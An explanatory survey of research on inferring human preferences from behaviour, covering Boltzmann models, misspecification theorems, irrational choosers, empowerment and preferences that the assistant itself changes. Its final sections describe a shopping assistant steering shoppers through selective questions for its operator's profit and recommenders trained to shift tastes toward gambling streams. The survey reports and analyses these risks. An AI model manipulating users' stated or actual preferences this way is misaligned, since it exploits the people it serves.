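When people tire of things, preferring an option more can make them less likely to choose it. Suppose a person chooses twice between snacks A and B, with β = 3 per dollar, and eating a snack lowers its value by $1 relative to the other. The observer sees only the second choice. If the snacks start equal, the person chooses A half the time. If A starts 50 cents ahead, the person will probably eat A first and want B next, so the chance of A falls to 33%. If A starts $2 ahead, the chance is 95%. An observer that saw both choices and knew that the person tires of snacks would not have this problem.

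Hong and colleagues tested the theorem with simulated people who misjudged how their actions would turn out or cared too little about the future. They also used a version of the video game Lunar Lander in which the observer has to infer the landing pad's location from how someone flies. One simulated pilot was still learning to fly. In all of these tests, reward error grew at most in proportion to D.

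They then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a single program to imitate them all. The human pilots tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the researchers shifted its model of the pilot from near-perfect towards the imitation program. This is encouraging, but each shift moved the model directly towards the behaviour it had to explain, and researchers trying to improve a human model don't know which direction that is. The pilots also knew where they wanted to land but lacked the skill to get there, so the test does not cover people who are still finding out what they want.

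### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in a model of the person leave the conclusions about their preferences intact when data are unlimited. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong β still ranks every course of action correctly and misjudges only how strong the preferences are. No other error in the model preserves that ranking.

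If the observer only needs to identify the best course of action, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more error, while a model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. The Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. A newcomer who wrongly expects to dislike facing the wall doesn't meet this condition, because they choose the window more often even though the wall would suit them better.

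A wrong β is harmless only if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three options worth 2, 1 and 0 to someone who examines them carefully. Suppose they are chatbot answers, and hurried readers prefer the best to either of the others only 60% of the time, but prefer the second to the third 88% of the time because that difference is easy to spot. The majority is right about every pair. But a Boltzmann model with a single β, fitted to any number of votes split equally among the pairs, ranks the second answer above the best, because the second's frequent wins over the third raise its score.

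Xing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes contain cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. These cycles are too large to be due to chance, and no single set of scores can reproduce them. Uneven attention could cause them, but so could pooling votes from people who want different things.

Errors about how people weigh the future can be more serious. A discount factor of 0.99 means that a reward one step later counts for 99% as much. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures error on a scale from 0, where the true and inferred rewards rank all courses of action the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. The error can reach about 0.5 if the observer assumes a discount factor that is wrong by any amount, or if the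 observer is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

This is possible because large positive and negative rewards can cancel out. Suppose a person whose true discount factor is 0.99 is indifferent to some action, and the observer assumes 0.98. The observer could infer that the action brings a reward of −980 today and 1,000 tomorrow, which add up to zero under its assumption. But at the person's true discount factor, the same rewards add up to 10, enough to outweigh a real preference worth 1. An observer that considers only simple reward functions may exclude such cases, but it may also exclude the true reward function.

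Hong and colleagues prove a more reassuring result about discounting, that D grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. The results don't conflict, because Hong and colleagues cap the size of the rewards and assume that only one reward function fits the data, which excludes cancelling sums. Their limit on D is also very loose. With five possible actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows D to be as high as 500. An observer that treated all five actions as equally likely could never have a D above 1.6.

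Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure reward error. Doubling every reward can produce a large measured error even though it changes no ranking, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but imply opposite preferences. With β = 1, if two options differ by 0.01 in reward, the person picks the better one 50.25% of the time. If the observer records 49.75% instead, it infers the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that errors this small can reverse the ranking under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the rewards, including the Boltzmann model. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), they add that the proof only establishes this problem for rewards very close to zero. In the example, the person would lose only 0.01 in reward if the assistant followed the reversed ranking.

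### Irrational behaviour that the observer understands

Irrational behavior can make a person's preferences easier to infer if the observer models the irrationality correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who had to plan several steps ahead and departed from perfect planning in one of eight ways, such as optimism, short-sightedness or Boltzmann noise. The observer knew the type and degree of irrationality. After 30 steps in small, randomly generated problems, the observer learned more about the rewards from seven of the eight types than from perfect planning, at least at some degree of irrationality. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

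Irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour when it varies more with those preferences. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever they wanted. An observer trying to infer their reward function therefore gave the true one a probability of about 25%, the same as before seeing them drive. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and otherwise merged. The typical probability of the true reward function rose to 50%.

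The benefit disappears if the observer mistakes the irrationality for random noise. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, its inferences could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because they do not look far enough ahead to see a larger, distant one. An observer that assumes they considered both rewards concludes that the nearby one is worth almost as much as the distant one.

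The observer can avoid this without an exact model of the person. Chan, Critch and Dragan found that knowing the type of irrationality but not its degree was enough in many cases to do better than the Boltzmann assumption. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than treating it as noise. They studied only simulated people, partly because nobody knows a real person's true rewards well enough to check what the observer infers.

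An evaluator who overlooks a security flaw may approve bad code, and an observer that assumes the evaluator saw the flaw will conclude that they do not mind it. According to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), an observer that knows how the evaluator misread the code can sometimes still infer their values correctly.

### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and who did not notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

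Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grids, where a person demonstrated a route and a robot inferred what the person wanted. They compared the robot's performance with how well it would have done if it had known which routes the person considered. A negative figure means that the robot happened to do better with the wrong assumption.

| Did the person consider the best route? | Routes the robot assumed the person considered | Average loss |
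|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the real ones and others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the real ones and others | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row. A few very large losses, including one of 24.7, produced the high average in the last row. In these cases, the person chose the better of two bad routes. The robot lacked information about the worse route and treated the choice as a rejection of several better ones, so it inferred that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava.

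Exchanging the person's routes with the robot's turns the case in the first row into the case in the second. If the person would demonstrate the same route in both cases, a loss in one becomes an equal gain in the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero when both cases are equally likely.

They suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people considered many options. That reduces the risk in the last row, but it would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot wrongly assumed that the shopper had considered an option they had missed. It would also be a poor assumption about someone still learning their tastes, who may never have thought of turning their desk to the wall.

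An observer could instead allow for the possibility that the person missed something. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to the shopper valuing the flashy packet $1 more or $1 less than the cheap one, and assumes β = 3 per dollar. If it assumes the shopper saw both packets, a single purchase of the flashy one raises the probability that they prefer it to 95%. If it allows a 50% chance that they never notice the cheap packet, the same purchase raises that probability to only 65%. After ten such purchases the probability is 62%, because someone who never notices the cheap packet will buy the flashy one every time, whichever they would prefer.

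### Choices that reinforce themselves

Suppose someone comes to like what they choose. They value two snacks, A and B, equally at first, and each choice raises the chosen snack's value by $0.18 and lowers the other's by the same amount, the average change that Zylberberg and colleagues estimated. Each time they choose A, its lead over B grows by $0.36. If they follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 3 per dollar, they are about 75% likely to choose A again after choosing it once, 90% after choosing it twice and 96% after three times.

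If this person's preferences had stayed equal, the chance of choosing the same snack four times in a row would be 12.5%. Instead, it is 64%. An observer that assumes fixed preferences will usually conclude that the person strongly preferred that snack from the start.

Suppose three observers each see a person choose snack A over snack B five times in a row. Each observer starts by giving equal probability to three possibilities: A was originally worth 50 cents more to the person, the snacks were worth the same, or B was worth 50 cents more. The observers differ only in how much they think each choice raises A's value relative to B's.

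| Assumed change in the gap per choice | A was originally better | The snacks were equal | B was originally better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| $0.20 | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| $0.36 (correct) | 67% | 29% | 4% |

The observer that underestimates the reinforcement comes much closer to the correct answer than the one that ignores it, similar to what Chan, Critch and Dragan found for other kinds of irrationality. Five more choices of A would make the fixed-preference observer 99% sure that A was originally better. The correct observer would stay at 67%, because by then the person would almost certainly choose A again whatever their original preference was.

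The observer can even get the original ranking backwards. If A starts 10 cents ahead, the person still picks B first 43% of the time, and that choice makes B more likely next time. About 38% of such people end up choosing B almost every time, compared with 6.5% when A starts 50 cents ahead. Those who do no longer choose the originally better snack most often, so they fail Skalse and Abate's condition, and seeing more of their choices only makes the observer more certain of the wrong ranking.

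The optimistic theorem of Hong and colleagues offers little protection here, mainly because the fixed-preference model is no longer nearly right. Once someone who started out indifferent has settled on a snack, equal preferences predict a 50% chance for a choice that is almost certain, and D approaches 0.69. If the original gap was at most $1 either way, even the value of c for the observer's own model gives an error limit of $1.85, whereas a random guess within that range could be wrong by at most $1 about this person, whose true gap is zero. A smaller problem is that the theorem needs a strong form of log-concavity. A greater original liking for A still makes A more likely next time, whatever the person has chosen so far, but this effect fades as the gap widens, which weakens the log-concavity.

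The fixed-preference observer is far too confident if it is estimating the person's original preference, but it is right about what the person wants now. After five choices, A is ahead by $1.80 for someone who started out indifferent, so an assistant ordering today's snack should order A.

The original preference matters for other decisions. If the person first chose A only because it was on offer, their later loyalty does not show that the offer led them to a better snack, because they would have become just as attached to B if they had started with B. The original preference may also better predict what they will want after a long break, since there is little evidence on how long these changes last.

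Even the present preference is uncertain, because the $1.80 figure rests on the assumption that choosing A made the person like it more. Habit or a passing craving could produce a similar run of choices.

The order of the choices can help distinguish a fixed preference from one that is reinforced by each choice. Someone with a fixed preference is as likely to pick the other snack on the hundredth occasion as on the second, while someone whose choices reinforce themselves does most of their switching early. But an observer that arrives after the fifth choice may see the person choose only A, which a strong original preference would explain just as well.

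## Ways to depend less on an assumed human model

Observers drew different conclusions from the same five snack choices because they assumed different human models. Learning both the model and the preferences from the person's behaviour would be safer, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to identify the model. Any behaviour fits many combinations of a reward function and a decision rule, and favouring the simplest combinations does not pick out the right one.

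### One behaviour and three explanations

Suppose a person always turns their desk to the window on dry days and to the wall on wet days. Here are three explanations:

| Rewards | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| 1 for the window on dry days and the wall on wet days, 0 otherwise | Choose the layout with the highest reward |
| −1 for the window on dry days and the wall on wet days, 0 otherwise | Choose the layout with the lowest reward |
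| 0 for everything | Window on dry days and wall on wet days, whatever the rewards |

Three people can behave identically even though the first gets what they want every day, the second never does, and the third doesn't care. Watching them for longer doesn't help to tell them apart. Asking them doesn't help either, at least in theory, because their answers are also behaviour that all three explanations can account for. The problem remains even if the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

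An assistant that knows nothing about the decision rule can guarantee very little. Suppose each layout is worth between −1 and 1. If the assistant picks the window, it could lose 2, because the window might be worth −1 and the wall 1. If it tosses a coin, it can still lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no strategy can guarantee better in general, because for every strategy there is some reward function where the loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

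When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. An explanation that fits must reproduce everything the person does, so its program can't be much shorter than one that only describes the behaviour. Each explanation in the table adds only a line or two to such a program, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

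A more believable explanation might be that the person likes daylight, finds rain on the glass distracting, and overestimates how much it will distract them. The program for that explanation is longer because it has to specify how large the mistake is and when it happens. Even if it were the shortest program, the observer could reverse both the rewards and the decision rule to get an explanation in which the person hates daylight and seeks out what they hate. That program would be almost as short and fit the person's behavior just as well.

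Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, but only argue that the believable ones are more complex. One of their reasons is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice in the Allais paradox was rational, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. The proof also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the believable explanation takes a single character. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

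### The assumptions people share

People nevertheless infer each other's preferences all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls with a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe from his confidence that he has those cards.

Anyone who watched Alice outside the game could probably tell whether she wanted Bob or money. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong attributes this to the assumptions observers bring with them. An Alice who wants Bob but behaves in every situation like someone who wants money is logically possible, but she does not fit anyone's idea of a human being. People mostly agree on when someone is angry, and they mostly agree that being drunk impairs judgement. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible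 in theory, but doable in practice", and suggests extracting the assumptions people already use and giving them to the AI.

A commenter objected that these assumptions are as hard to identify from behaviour as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed that extracting them is no easier, but thought researchers could do it by looking inside the brain for the situations people imagine and how they label some outcomes as better than others. The commenter doubted that neuroscientists would be able to do this within ten years.

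Armstrong's proposal works best for settled preferences. A newcomer may never have imagined their desk against the wall, so there may be no label to find. Other people's judgement may not help either, since a friend who sees the desk at the window every day could easily assume the newcomer likes it there.

The proof shows that every method of inferring preferences needs an assumption that cannot come from the data, not that inference is hopeless. Researchers have tried several ways to weaken that assumption.

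### Building known biases into the inference

If researchers know how people tend to go wrong, they can put those errors into the human model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to rewards that are close at hand. In their model, a reward that is d steps away counts for

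$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

of its full value, where k sets the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, and $100 in 30 days feels like only $3.23. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger sum and changes their mind when the day comes.

The same thing can happen on the way to lunch. Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to someone and a doughnut is worth 6. The café is five minutes away, and the route passes a doughnut shop after three minutes. With k = 1 per minute, the café meal feels worth 1.67 at the start and the doughnut 1.5, so the person sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the café meal, still two minutes away, 3.33, so they eat the doughnut. A person who foresees this may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

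Evans and colleagues' model calculates how well many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases explain a person's route. In one test, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, since taking the longer route could be a way to avoid temptation.

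The researchers could not check whether this was true, because they had invented the walker. They asked 50 people instead, and 54% said the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. In other tests, people agreed with the model more clearly. After being told that the walker knew the area, 120 people rated explanations for the detour or for giving in at the shop, and they rated temptation highest. But agreement with human judges shows only that the model's assumptions match theirs, and those assumptions may be wrong.

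The designer also has to list the possible biases in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer that considered only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

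### Learning the decision rule

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such lists by having a neural network learn how a person turns rewards into plans. They simulated 12 kinds of people walking around small grids that contained rewards and penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half of the 12 kinds also made Boltzmann errors. The network had to infer the rewards in each grid, and the researchers measured how much of the available reward an assistant would earn by acting on the network's inferences.

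To get around the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that each person plans the same way in every grid, and added a second assumption that differed between versions. In one version, the observer was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids and could learn the person's decision rule from those. In another, it was given none of the rewards, but the network started out imitating a perfect planner and adjusted from there.

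Averaged over the 12 kinds of people, the two versions earned 89.5% and 86.4% of the available reward. The same kind of network earned 79.7% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% when it assumed perfect planning. Learning the decision rule therefore helped, but the researchers also found that a neural network is a poor substitute for exact planning. An exact planner earned 98.1% for people who planned perfectly, but this advantage depended on a correct assumption about the person. It earned only 8.7% when otherwise perfect planners made Boltzmann errors, and it averaged 71.9% over all 12 kinds of people, well below both learned versions.

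The results also include the case without the further assumption. The table gives the figures for people who planned perfectly. Its first column of numbers shows how often each method predicted the person's next step after the researchers moved the walls.

| Method | Steps predicted correctly | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with no further assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
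| Learned from grids with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The model that predicted behaviour best was almost useless for working out what the person wanted, and the most useful model for that was the worst predictor. The unconstrained network also earned the same 2.6% whichever of the 12 kinds of people it had watched. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A flexible enough network can store the behaviour in the decision rule, as in the third row of the desk table, and the rewards it infers are then meaningless.

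### People who are consistently wrong

A less ambitious approach keeps the assumption that people usually do well but drops the assumption that their errors are independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A on four days running, although route B is shorter. If the observer knows that the person only wants to arrive quickly, the standard Boltzmann model treats each day as a separate slip and still expects route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies, meaning rules for what to do in every situation:

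$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi)\big)$$

Here J(π) is the total reward that a person following policy π can expect. A person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but once they have a policy they stick to it, so someone who has taken route A for four days will probably take it on the fifth.

This could also make an observer less overconfident about preferences. If it assumes that the person picked a route once and has followed it since, it counts the four days as one piece of evidence about which route they prefer, instead of four.

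Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The standard Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. Their model did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other players, although its only human data came from the game in progress, which lasted less than three minutes.

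The researchers gave the model the players' goals and left inferring rewards to future work. They argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the rewards are known, it can't recover the rewards from behaviour either. Shah and colleagues' exact planner is a counterexample, since it predicted only a quarter of the steps and still found nearly all the reward. The new model also assumes that a person's policy stays the same. If someone tries route B on the fifth day, likes it and switches for good, their policy has changed, and the model can't explain why.

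### A human model for training an assistant

Researchers training an assistant also need a simulated person for it to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models for their Minecraft building game. Two pursued the goal as efficiently as possible, one of them approximating Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses, and three combined imitation with planning. The table shows four of the eight. A lower "surprise" score means that the model gave higher probability to the actions of real people building alone.

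| Simulated person | Surprise at real players' actions | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Efficient planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The imitators predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but the building speed much more realistic. Assistants trained with these planning imitators worked best overall when the researchers paired them with the other simulated people.

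Real players rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. The players did not try assistants trained with any of the other seven human models, so the evidence for the planning imitators' advantage over plain imitators comes only from simulations.

In the game, all the players could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint. People who design a house while building it will change their minds when they see how the first wall looks, and none of the eight models covers that. An assistant trained with these models would probably treat a change of plan as a mistake, or as evidence about a goal the person had from the start.

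### What a perfect predictor would know

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained further on Psych-101, a dataset that describes 160 psychology experiments in words and contains more than 10 million human decisions. Unlike the small networks fitted to bandit tasks, Centaur is meant to work across every kind of experiment. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, it predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

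Critics doubt that Centaur's predictions come from understanding the tasks. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that the model may not need to consider the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, describe a fundamental limitation in how it understands instructions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they changed the questions to say "Please choose option A", which a model that understood its instructions should obey. Ding compares Centaur to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers. A test won't reveal such tricks if they work on its questions as well as on the training questions.

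Centaur can also behave in ways that no person could. Critics quoted by Science (2025) point out that it recalls too many digits and responds with superhuman reaction times. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole participant's behaviour from scratch. A model can predict the next choice well by relying on the choices the real person has just made, but training an assistant with simulated people requires generating behaviour from scratch.

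Some evidence on this point favours Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of how people choose by running experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and report that theories developed this way can generalise to humans. Centaur must therefore have captured something about human choice beyond the quirks of its training questions, even if it does not work the way a mind does. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions, in particular, the inference that a model shares people's mental processes because it matches their behaviour.

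The argument about shortcuts matters less for an assistant than it seems. Even if Centaur's successors predicted every human choice perfectly, they would have the same information that Armstrong and Mindermann assumed their observer had at the outset, and all three explanations of the desk would still fit. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. A perfect model would predict that this person will smoke tomorrow, and an assistant that treated that prediction as a preference would buy the cigarettes.

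### Fitting people to the model

Researchers can keep the assumed model and change how people answer to fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Players lose a point for each move, gain one for each coin and gain 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of short clips of a moving vehicle.

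There are at least two reasonable ways to compare the clips. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination. In clip A, it drives away for three moves and picks up a coin. In clip B, it drives towards the destination for three moves and picks up nothing. Clip A scores −2 and clip B scores −3, so someone who adds up the points prefers A. But the vehicle in A is now eight moves away and can finish with at most 40 points, while the one in B can finish with 45, so someone who judges the quality of the driving prefers B.

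Most reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes that people compare clips by adding up the points. If they judge the driving instead, an algorithm trained on their preference for B may wrongly learn that coins are bad. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to move people towards one rule or the other. They displayed each clip's score under the rule, taught people to calculate the score, or reworded the question. To encourage people to add up the points, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage them to judge the driving, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

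| Intervention | Intended rule | Answers moved towards the rule | Algorithm learned better rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Adding up points | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the score | Judging the driving | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule | Adding up points | Yes | No |
| Teaching the rule | Judging the driving | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule, then switching to a new game | Adding up points | Yes | Yes |
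| Teaching the rule, then switching to a new game | Judging the driving | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Adding up points | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Judging the driving | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the score had a clear effect but isn't usable in practice, because computing the score requires the rewards that the algorithm is trying to learn. Teaching worked well within one game, but in the new game, people who had learned to judge the driving did no better than the control group, perhaps because the training had tired them. The control group was also already fairly close to that rule, which left less room to improve.

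These results are less certain than they look in the table. The teaching and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests compared individual answers, so ten people judging 50 pairs each counted as about 500 observations, although one person's answers tend to be similar. In the new game, the learned rewards improved even where the answers had not moved towards the rule, so the improvement there had some other cause, possibly chance.

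Rewording a question can also fail to have the intended effect. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. They then tried to get people to consider both the points in a clip and the prospects at its end by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question did not move people significantly towards the intended rule, but it did move them significantly towards judging the driving.

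People's answers also depend on what they think the AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver and far worse for a clumsy one. Suppose the inland road is worth 0, and the cliff road is worth 10 if the car drives well and −10 if it doesn't. Someone who expects the car to drive well 90% of the time values the cliff road at 8 and recommends it. If the trained car drives well only 30% of the time, the cliff road is actually worth −4.

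In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues changed people's preferences by changing their beliefs about the AI's abilities. It therefore seems a sensible precaution to tell people how capable the AI is likely to be. Telling them this is also easier to justify than teaching them a rule, because it corrects a mistaken belief and leaves them to decide what they value.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change only how people express their preferences. They could assume they had done this because they had taught everyone the value of a coin. When people have their own tastes, nobody can check whether the preferences themselves have changed too. Experiments on constructed preferences suggest that asking someone about immediate outcomes may lead them to care more about those outcomes. The algorithm would then learn a preference that the interface had helped to create.

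### Expanding what a person can do

The last approach tries to avoid inferring preferences at all. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, and Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, propose assistants that increase a person's empowerment, meaning the person's ability to bring about different outcomes. A standard way to measure empowerment is

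$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\, S')$$

where A is the person's action, S′ is the state of the world afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the person could act. If the person can reliably bring about any one of n different outcomes, their empowerment is log₂ n.

Someone whose desk is too heavy to move has 0 bits of empowerment over its position. If an assistant puts the desk on wheels and it can go in four places, their empowerment rises to 2 bits. The assistant has helped without knowing where the person wants the desk, and the help is still useful if the person changes their mind next month.

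However, the measure counts outcomes regardless of whether they matter to the person. A dimmer switch with 16 settings adds 4 bits, twice as much as the wheels. If the assistant could provide only one of the two, it would install the dimmer, even for someone whose back hurts at the current desk position. To choose the wheels for that reason, it would need some model of what people want. The designer therefore has to choose which outcomes to count, and that choice substitutes for the human model.

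An assistant that maximizes empowerment also gives less help than it could to someone who is still learning what they like. Once the desk is on wheels, the person can already move it to the wall, so encouraging them to try it there doesn't raise the empowerment score. Participants in the shopping game could buy any fruit on offer, but many stopped before they had found all the good ones, and this kind of assistant would not have encouraged them to keep looking.

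### People who revise their preferences

Empowerment is the only one of these approaches that doesn't need a stable preference. The others hold something fixed that a person may be changing. Shah and colleagues assume that a person decides in the same way in the first grid and the last, which isn't true of someone who is learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues hold the rewards fixed by teaching them to people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that a person's choices improve, but they still need a fixed reward function to define improvement.

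Evans and colleagues also hold preferences fixed, but their method would be the easiest to extend because they write the human model as a short computer program. A designer could add a line that updates what the person expects from each layout, or one that makes the person like a layout more after choosing it. Each added line gives the observer more ways to explain the same choices, so the observer would need more varied evidence to reach a conclusion.

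Predictive models could help supply that evidence. Suppose a model trained on many newcomers forecasts that someone who now has a 10% chance of choosing the wall would have an 80% chance after spending a month at each layout. An assistant could then assume that people usually choose what suits them once they have tried the alternatives. This assumption is weaker than assuming that they choose well today, and it gives the assistant a reason to suggest the wall.

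The forecast would be misleading if people come to like whatever they have used most recently. To check, the assistant could use the model to make two forecasts, one for a person who spends the first month at the window and one for a person who spends it at the wall. If the person ends up preferring the wall in both, they have probably discovered something about what suits them. If they end up preferring the most recent layout in both, the assistant would determine their preference by choosing the order.

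## When the assistant's help changes the preference

An assistant that picks what someone watches, reads or compares can shape what they want. For example, it might influence which desk layout they prefer by choosing the order in which it presents the options.

An assistant can steer someone through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) considers a shopping assistant whose operator profits from one product. The assistant can favor that product without ranking it higher, by asking about the attribute on which it does best. Suppose a shopper cares a lot about a laptop's battery and a little about its weight. If the assistant asks only about weight, the shopper truthfully says that lighter is better, and a recommender that follows this answer picks a light laptop with a poor battery. In a test with simulated shoppers, a mild commercial instruction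 had no effect, but an explicit instruction to steer through questions did. The simulated shoppers' preferences stayed the same, and only the record of them was misleading. A long discussion of weight might also make a real shopper care more about it.

### A reward function that moves

Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP has a whole family of reward functions, one for each value of θ, and the assistant's action a can change θ as well as the state s:

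$$P(s_{t+1},\, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\, \theta_t,\, a_t)$$

In the assistance game, the person's preferences, θ, stay fixed. Here θ can change at every step, so the same event can be good under today's θ and bad under tomorrow's, and the model doesn't specify which θ to judge it by.

Suppose an assistant picks what someone watches on three evenings. At first, the viewer would score an evening of documentaries at 5, quiz shows at 3 and gambling streams at −5. But whatever they watch becomes their favourite by the end of the evening. After an evening of quiz shows, they score quiz shows at 8 and anything else at 2 or less. After an evening of gambling streams, they score gambling streams at 10 and, again, anything else at 2 or less.

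| Plan for all three evenings | Total by the initial taste | Total by the taste at the start of each evening | Total by the final taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | **15** | 15 | 15 |
| Quiz shows | 9 | **19** | 24 |
| Gambling streams | −15 | 15 | **30** |

In the middle column, quiz shows earn 3 on the first evening and 8 on each of the next two. Mixing the programmes doesn't beat the best plan in any column. The initial taste therefore favours documentaries, the current taste favours quiz shows, and the final taste favours gambling streams.

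Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best according to every reward function the person could reach. They also point out that two stories with the same mathematics can produce different intuitions. If the third option were a running club that the person dreads at first and loves by the end, the last column would look like good advice.

### Why training can favour influence

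A recommender trained by reinforcement learning typically maximises total engagement, such as clicks. Each click reflects the user's taste at that moment, so the total corresponds to the middle column, even if the designers assumed a single fixed reward function. The algorithm treats a change in the user's taste like any other consequence of its actions, so training favours any change that leads to more clicks later.

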